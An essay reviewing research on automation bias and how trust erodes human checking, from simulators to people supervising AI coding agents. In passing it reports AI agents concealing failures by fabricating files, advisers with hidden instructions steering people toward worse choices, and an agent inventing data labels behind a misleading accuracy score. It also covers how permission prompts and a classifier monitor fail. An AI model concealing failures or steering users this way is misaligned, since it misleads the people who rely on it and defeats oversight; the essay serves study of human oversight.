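One weakness of the students' reports is that they came after the decision. A student might have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason, and then remembered a value that fitted it. The share of errors due to looking without seeing is also very uncertain with so few cases. The 95% interval for the share who had checked everything runs from about 17% to 77%. In earlier experiments in the same laboratory, up to half of the people who followed wrong advice had opened all the information they needed, so these five were not a fluke.

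A similar failure occurs in visual search, where eye-tracking studies cited by Dewis and colleagues found that people looking directly at a target were more likely to dismiss it when it was rare than when it was common. Researchers call these misses "look but fail to see" errors.

These misses are evidence against any version of the loop in which trust works only by reducing the number of checks. The five students had made all the required checks, so an employer who audited their work from the computer's log would have found nothing wrong.

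### Whether trust makes checks shallower

A defender of the loop can reply that trust affects how carefully people look as well as how often. Someone who is sure a diagnosis is right may open the readings as a formality and see the values they expect. Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for this.

In the small model of the loop, halving d, the chance that a check finds a failure, has the same effect as checking half as many cases. With the numbers used earlier, a supervisor who checks everything would then perceive a failure rate of 2.8% instead of 4.6%.

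Judging the machine only by its checked cases also fails as a safeguard when the checks are shallow. If trust makes each check half as likely to reveal a failure, the supervisor finds failures in 2.25% of checked cases instead of 4.5%, which looks like solid evidence that the machine is improving.

So far there is little evidence that trust makes attention shallower. Gouraud's volunteers rated the reliable autopilot as less mentally demanding, which might mean that they processed the display less deeply. But they also had 22 fewer collisions to prevent with it, which alone would make the work easier. Their thoughts did not wander more when they trusted the autopilot more, which is some evidence against the effect, though a person can think about a task and still do it carelessly. Reichenbach and colleagues did not report whether the four students who looked without seeing trusted the aid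 more than the others.

An experiment could settle this by having all participants open the same readings for the same length of time. The experimenters would tell half of them that the aid was nearly perfect and the other half that it often made mistakes. Occasionally, they would blank the screen and ask what the last reading had been. If the first group remembered less, that would show that believing in the aid made their checks shallower.

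## Trust and checking when people supervise AI assistants and agents

An AI assistant answers questions or drafts text. An AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what goes wrong. Both usually run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of text. The people who use them also supervise them, and may have to check an argument or a thousand lines of code instead of a gauge. Many of the errors are hard to see, and the loop between trust and checking should be strongest when that is so. So far, though, most of the evidence covers only single links in the loop, and some of it has simpler explanations.

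### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design agents damages the human oversight those agents depend on. Users have to get their work done while judging whether each step is safe and correct, and the agent's plans, commands and reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. The agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, and users tire of this and approve without paying much attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time, they also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" and connect this with Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

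They describe a second feedback loop, which runs through training. Developers often train models on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In the small model of the loop, everyone who uses the next version would then be less likely to find a failure when they check, including people who check carefully.

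This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues took no measurements of their own. One of their sources for approval fatigue is *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of their evidence on mental decline comes from people who wrote essays with AI, which differs from supervising an agent for months. They present the training loop as a possibility. They cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, but that doesn't show that the agents learned to do so from inattentive users.

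Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The tasks do differ in that way, but whether people adapt is an empirical question, and some data on their behaviour are now available.

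### From approving to interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required users by default to approve each action, although they could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. A "turn" here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

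| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", and that the rise in interruptions suggests active monitoring. On this view, experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than supervising less.

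Anthropic did not measure trust, however, and automatic approval could have risen without it. Everyone started with manual approval, so some people may have needed time to find the setting they wanted. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been happy to leave an agent alone from the start.

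The increase in interruptions is hard to interpret. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn contains more actions and more opportunities to interrupt. If turns contained twice as many actions, users who interrupted 9% of them would be intervening slightly less per action than when they interrupted 5%. People also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring an agent in real time and steering it, and a count of interruptions mixes the two.

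Users also interrupt only when they notice something, so the count of interruptions leaves out the problems they missed. Problems must be hard to notice during the longest turns. By early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching.

The best evidence for a sensible shift comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less makes sense when the agent needs less correcting. But Claude itself classified the sessions as successes or failures, so an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed could have counted as a success, like an unchecked failure in the small model.

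### How much the approvals were worth

Users who stop approving every step lose little protection if they were catching few problems anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working in a test environment. They believed they were in a general coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

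Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused.

This is a very large failure of checking. The exact monitoring gap is unknown, because measuring it would require seeing how many of the commands testers recognise when they have been told to look out for danger. The classifier's result suggests that most of the commands were recognisable.

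The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but a long run of safe commands could also have raised the testers' trust or made them less ready to notice a rare danger. Anthropic reports no trust ratings that could separate these explanations. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have already been the fastest clickers. The full loop can't explain the fall, because each tester received only one dangerous command and so had no earlier miss that could have kept trust too high.

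About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have brought a habit of approving from their everyday work, or they may have reasoned that nothing of their own was at stake in a test environment, in which case they would be more careful with their own code. By contrast, the students in the spacecraft experiment were clearly told to cross-check every diagnosis, and most of them caught the wrong one.

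Anthropic also points out that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show how carefully users check, because if at least 97% of the commands are safe, someone who reads every one carefully will approve about as many as someone who reads none. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having found anything wrong with it.

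These results make it easier to defend the experienced users who turned approvals off. A check that catches one dangerous command in seven is poor protection, and it takes attention away from reviewing the finished work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it used the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. But a bias would have to be very large to explain the difference between catch rates of 13.6% and 89%. Users now depend on the classifier, which let through 11% of the dangerous commands, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails applies to it too.

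### Accepting wrong answers

Studies of AI assistants provide more evidence about trust itself, mostly by comparing different people. A 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University linked greater confidence in generative AI to less critical thinking. This is consistent with trust reducing checking, but both confidence and critical thinking were self-reported, and how much people check may instead influence their confidence.

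*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School paper on what people did with AI answers. People who trusted AI more were more prone to "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an answer without thinking it through. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, when people used the AI and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73% of the time, overrode it and got the right answer 20% of the time, and overrode it but still got the answer wrong 7% of the time. The 73% covers only cases in which people had used the AI, so it may leave out many of the people who doubted it most.

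Self-selection is less of a problem in the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The 3,132 participants could decline to answer any of the questions, which were difficult and chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined, whether they had to request the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

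A person who realises that they don't know something has a reason to look it up. If a fluent answer removes the sense of not knowing, it also removes a reason to check. The result is similar to that of the loop, but it happens at the first question, before good performance has built any trust.

Financial incentives only partly changed this behaviour. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less and admitted ignorance more often. Some of the neglect must therefore have been a choice about effort, as Moray's argument about rational attention suggests. The experimenters selected questions that the AI would get wrong, so the results don't show whether following it is a bad policy for ordinary questions, which it may usually get right.

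### Experts and judgement calls

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial on decisions that have no right answer. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what, used Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend either expanding or ending it. They made four choices between defensible methods, such as whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

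The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) reasonably concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence.

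The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent leaned toward a recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

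None of this is a monitoring gap, because the agent's option was not a failure that the specialists could have detected. They may have been persuaded by a good argument, or had no strong preference and taken the suggestion to save time. Using the agent also seems to have helped overall. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, states that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

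In the same report, neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far the specialists followed the agent. If trust were the main reason specialists followed the agent, the more trusting ones should have followed it more. But with only 50 people, nearly all of whom usually went along with the agent, the trial could easily have missed such a difference. It was also a single session, so it could not show whether trust grew or checking declined with use.

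The trial undermines the common assumption that the expert makes the important decisions and the agent does the calculations. An organisation that relies on 20 experts for independent opinions may get something closer to one opinion if they all use the same model.

### Errors that do not reveal themselves

Checking an agent's work may require redoing much of it, whereas a person reading a cockpit gauge can tell within a second whether the pointer is out of range. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals attempt a data-science hiring test with a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes for a task that job applicants normally had several days to do without AI.

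The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that, as the instructions stated, did not record who had left. Unless the participant intervened, the agent made up the missing labels, for example by counting people who attended few meetings as likely leavers. It then trained a model to predict those labels from the same columns it had used to make them up. The reported accuracy was 90% or more, but the model had only learned the agent's own rule. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error.

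People who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to break the problem into parts and question the agent's assumptions, and they got less done. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their work was not clearly better or worse. With only 20 people, a correlation between trust and quality had to exceed about .44 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

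The formula for how often to check implies that a check that takes 100 times as long is worth making only a tenth as often, so skipping some checks is reasonable here. But even a long check may still miss the failure. In Ma's task, someone without the relevant training could read the whole notebook and see only a high accuracy score.

When code crashes, the chance that the user notices the failure without checking is close to 100%, and their trust will soon reflect how often it happens. For an invented outcome with a high accuracy score, that chance may be close to zero, which is the case in which checking collapsed in the small model. Anthropic makes a related point about its figures on experienced users, which is that people can run software to see whether it works, while verifying output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The relatively healthy pattern among programmers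 may therefore not carry over to other professions.

Even when users notice an agent's failure, they may notice it late. If a program written in March loses customer records in September, the user may not remember which parts the agent wrote, and may blame a colleague or a later change. The user's trust in the agent will fall only if the user notices the failure and traces it to the agent.

Polished work may also discourage questions. *Anthropic Study Reveals Users Skip Critical Checks on AI-Generated Code* (Dicki, 2026) reports that, in 9,830 conversations with Claude, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning when it produced a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The difference is small, and some of those users may have tested the code outside the conversation instead.

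More direct evidence indicates that people still think well of a machine when its failures are hidden. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial and emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

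The spacecraft experiment left out this half of the loop. People's opinion of the advisers fell somewhat, which suggests that some of them noticed something. Sabour and colleagues asked about helpfulness, which is close to trust but not the same, and the experiment does not show whether those people would have checked the adviser's next suggestion less carefully.

Supervising several agents at once can also hide failures, because one agent may work around another's mistake, like the controllers Bainbridge described. But if two agents disagree, that can alert the supervisor to an error that wouldn't have been visible in either one's work alone. This helps less if both run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. Each additional agent also leaves the supervisor less time to check the others.

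A new model version can change an agent's reliability overnight, whereas a cockpit instrument stays much the same for years. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. This would fit with people carrying their trust over from one version to the next, although they may also have been taking on bigger projects. Anthropic believes its models could handle more independence than users gave them. If so, relying on trust formed with earlier versions made people too cautious.

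Inertia becomes dangerous when a new version makes different mistakes. Suppose an old version gets 10% of tasks wrong and half of its errors are obvious. A new version gets 6% wrong, but only a tenth of its errors are obvious. A user who never checks would notice only the obvious errors, which fall from 5% of tasks to 0.6%. The agent would seem more than eight times as reliable, but it makes only 40% fewer errors, and hidden errors rise from 5 to 5.4 per hundred tasks. Trust that was roughly right for the old version would be too high for the new one, even before the apparent improvement raises it further.

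### Rules for human oversight

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) notes that Article 14 requires overseers to stay alert to it. The article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Much of the duty falls on the provider, who must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of the bias. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

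Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard against it. Urging people to be especially attentive did not help in Mackworth's clock experiments, and few of the specialists who followed Claude's suggestions mentioned doing so when they explained their choices. An overseer can know about automation bias in general and still not recognise it in a decision that feels like their own.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes in a long chain of steps. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and allows developers to relax approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability. Relaxing them is sensible if somebody has examined the work used as evidence of reliability. If the organisation instead counts every run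 without a complaint as a success, it repeats the watch officer's mistake with the GPS.

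## What weakens the loop

Employers can try to help supervisors catch more automation failures by changing what supervisors have experienced, how they divide their attention, what they stand to lose, or what they can see. Researchers have tested all four kinds of remedy, mostly with students in simulators. Few of them also measured trust, so it is often unclear whether a remedy that works does so by breaking the loop.

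### Failures during training

Seeing a machine fail seems to weaken the loop more than hearing that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two with 24 engineering students and a version of the simulated spacecraft. The experimenters warned all the students that the automated aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter went over the fault records with them to make sure they noticed.

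In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid caught the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only warned | Had met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first silent fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second silent fault | 22% | 18% |

The difference on the first silent fault is very large, although it comes from only about ten students per group. By the second, the warned group had caught up, so they learned about as much from one real failure as the other group had from two in training. Training therefore helps mainly with the first failure, which matters a lot if that failure can run a ship aground. The warned students could learn from a fault they overlooked only because it soon pushed cabin conditions far out of range, revealing their mistake.

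Checking more often may not fully explain why some people catch faults that others miss. In one experiment, students who caught the first silent fault had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than students who missed it, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

Experiencing missed alarms in training did not make people check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, the training failures were wrong diagnoses instead. People who had experienced them verified later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, though still not completely. However, they did not check more often while the aid was silent.

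Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each function the automation performs. That takes simulator time, and trainers can include only the failures they think of. Choosing the wrong failures could even do harm if it taught people to expect every failure to be as easy to notice as the Royal Majesty's earlier GPS faults.

These results are compatible with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can reduce a bias without preventing it, and most of Bahner's students still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

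### Planting failures in everyday work

Many airports keep exposing security staff to failures after training ends. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners spot a threat, they press a button and learn at once whether it was planted. They also find out when they miss a planted image, whereas they might never learn that they had missed a real knife.

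Planting threats also makes them more common, so screeners should need less evidence to report one. At a rate of 2.9%, a screener who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should report a threat when the evidence is at least about 33 times more likely with a threat than without one. If real threats were in one bag in a million and nobody planted any, that ratio would have to be about a million.

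Laboratory studies give some support to this idea. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) describes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people did a short burst of searches with common targets and feedback. This made them more willing to report targets, and they stayed that way when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. They also raise more false alarms in this state, which at an airport means more bags to search by hand.

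*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that much of the research has found that people's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to reduce. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

The largest body of airport data shows that planted threats are a useful measure of performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. A screener one standard deviation above average on planted images would catch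 roughly 85%.

This doesn't show that planting threats improves detection, because every screener saw them, so there was no comparison group. Screeners caught more planted images over the years, but they may have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

Planted threats also have side effects. Buser and colleagues warn that once the system indicates that a bag contains no planted threat, screeners may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all. Images of planted threats can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 of these images and found that a planted item was easier to spot when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. About one image in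 six had this flaw, but without it the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planting threats in nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray distorted the results more. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images. An airport that didn't adjust its planted-image scores for these effects would overestimate how many real bombs its staff would find.

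The X-ray machines in Buser's study had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners were searching for threats themselves rather than supervising a machine that did. Planting failures in automation also makes the machine look worse than it is to supervisors who can't tell planted failures from real ones. Telling them which failures were planted shows them how rare real ones are, which gives them a reason to relax.

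For AI agents, planting failures is at least technically easy. Anthropic planted one per tester in its experiment on permission prompts, to measure checking. A follow-up could show participants several dangerous commands over a month, tell half of the participants which ones they had approved, and test whether that half caught more of the later commands.

### Handing the task back for a while

Supervisors can also take over the automated task from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. People worked for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the gauges. In the middle of the second session, some had to monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes. Until then, everyone had detected few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, the people who had taken over detected significantly more, while those whose automation had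 run throughout did not improve.

The loop doesn't readily explain this improvement, since ten minutes of manual work taught people nothing new about how often the automation failed. The manual work may have served as a break, like the telephone call in Mackworth's experiments. It also resembles Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets, because someone doing the task by hand has to deal with every fault, including those the automation would normally catch.

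Manual control means going without the automation for part of the time, here ten minutes in 90. That is acceptable for monitoring four gauges, but less so when the automation does the job much better than a person can, or when taking over from it is risky. With an AI agent that writes code, a person might need more than ten minutes of manual work just to find their place in the program.

Ordinary practice does not have the same effect. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Even an hour of practice did not help. Someone who practises steering, managing fuel and watching gauges may get better at all three without learning when to look away from the first two to check the gauges.

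Variable-priority training tries to teach people how to divide their attention among tasks. Trainees practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most, so they learn how much their performance on each task drops when they give it less attention. Stasch and Mack's participants adjusted in this way, but they had explicit instructions about priorities throughout. A trained supervisor has to keep giving some priority to a machine that rarely fails, without being told to.

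Varying the automation's reliability also improved detection in the 1993 experiment, but employers are unlikely to want to make a machine less reliable every ten minutes. Brief returns to manual control may offer some of the same benefit without adding failures.

### Accountability, company and reminders

People might check automation more if they expected to answer for their mistakes. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two experiments in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was right, and they made fewer errors.

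Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, and it made no significant difference to their performance. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can add little. A later analysis did find a link between performance and how accountable the pilots said they felt. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case an employer can't increase checking by announcing that everyone is accountable.

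Money had a clearer effect in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people followed an AI's bad advice less when they had a financial stake in being right. But an employer has to find out which answers are right before rewarding them, and the supervisor was supposed to check that.

Adding a second person may not improve monitoring. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simulated flight with tracking, navigation and gauge tasks. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the students working alone. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events, about the average in this experiment, two people checking independently should both miss only about 10%.

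The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and may have had little attention left for the instruments, though real co-pilots have other work too. Each member of a pair may also have relied on the other, or both may have relied on the aid. Either could lead them to miss the same things, in which case the second person adds expense but little protection.

Skitka also added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, which made no difference. A reminder that appears with every instruction, right or wrong, doesn't help people tell which ones to doubt. Permission prompts in coding agents have the same weakness.

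Only training helped, and it helped only with wrong instructions. Students who had learned that they could verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average, and students who had learned that they must verify them followed 3.31. A third group, who also heard about the two typical errors people make with automation and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. This explanation took a few minutes, and the third group made about a third fewer errors than the first. Skitka reports that the third group also did significantly better than the second, but judging by the spread of the scores, a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in seven.

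None of the training reduced how many unannounced events students missed. When the aid is silent, people have to remember to look without a cue, whereas a wrong instruction appears on the screen and gives them something to check.

### Making failures easier to see

Automation can leave more of the decision to people. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the aid that made recommendations. Rovira and colleagues found much the same in 2007 for command-and-control decisions.

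But in the spacecraft simulator, aids that did more for the operator did not produce more automation bias than aids that did less. In a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, people spent more time cross-checking when the aid would carry out the repair itself unless they vetoed it. They had a fixed time to veto, and this difference in time pressure may explain the result. Limiting an aid to providing information also gives up some of its benefit when it is right, which is most of the time.

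Another approach is to keep the recommendation but show how much confidence it deserves. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave some pilots in an icing simulation a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence in its own judgement. These pilots had fewer ice-related stalls than pilots without the display, and were more likely to change an initial response that proved wrong. The display could help because it varied from case to case, unlike the word "Verify".

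A warning display works only if the machine detects that something is wrong and people notice the display. The Royal Majesty's GPS detected the problem, but the crew didn't notice the display. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) lists the salience of such indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. Connecting the louder external alarm would probably have helped the ship more than any amount of training the crew to trust GPS less.

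In the small model of the loop, checking increases when more of the missed failures become apparent. If half of the failures that checks missed became apparent anyway, instead of a fifth, checking would settle at 91% instead of 71% for a machine that fails in 5% of cases. For a machine that fails in 1% of cases, it would settle at about 11% instead of just under 5%, still well short of the 20% that a supervisor who knew the true failure rate would choose.

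An employer could also have somebody else examine a random sample of cases and tell the supervisor how many had failed. If the supervisor relied on that figure instead of the absence of complaints, they would no longer hold the false belief that drives the loop. This would be expensive when the machine is reliable. If 1% of cases failed and inspections found 90% of failures, the inspector would need to examine about 330 cases for a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

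An easier version is to record how many cases the supervisor checked alongside how many failures they found. "No failures in 12 checks" is much less reassuring than "no failures this month", although both may describe the same month. No experiment covered here has tested whether such a record changes how much people check.

Alarms that warn of the automation's own failures have a drawback too, because most alarms are false when failures are rare. Suppose a machine fails in one case in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of the failures but also sounds in 1% of the cases that are fine. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common reason people neglect automation, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the problem was.

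### Why lowering trust is a poor aim

Another of Skitka's experiments illustrates the problem with trying to get workers to check more by making them trust machines less in general. Eighty students did the simulated flight tasks, half with the aid and half without. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events that required a response.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
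|---|---|---|
| On the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| On the 12 events it got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| On all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students who distrusted the aid enough to ignore it would have got about six more of the difficult events right but about eleven more of the others wrong. Ignoring it would be better only if a mistake on a difficult event were nearly twice as bad as a mistake on one of the others. That might well be true in aviation, but then the remedy is to check the aid where its mistakes are dangerous and use it everywhere else.

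The students with the aid underrated it. They estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Even so, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, so lower trust may have helped a little. But underrating the aid did not make the group watch the gauges as closely as the students who had no aid.

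Too much checking can also do as much harm as too little. In the formula for how often to check a machine, checking ten times as often as one should leads to about five times the minimum loss, exactly the same as checking a tenth as often as one should. Overchecking takes attention away from other tasks, and whoever investigates a mistake in one of those tasks may never connect it with distrust of a machine that was working properly.
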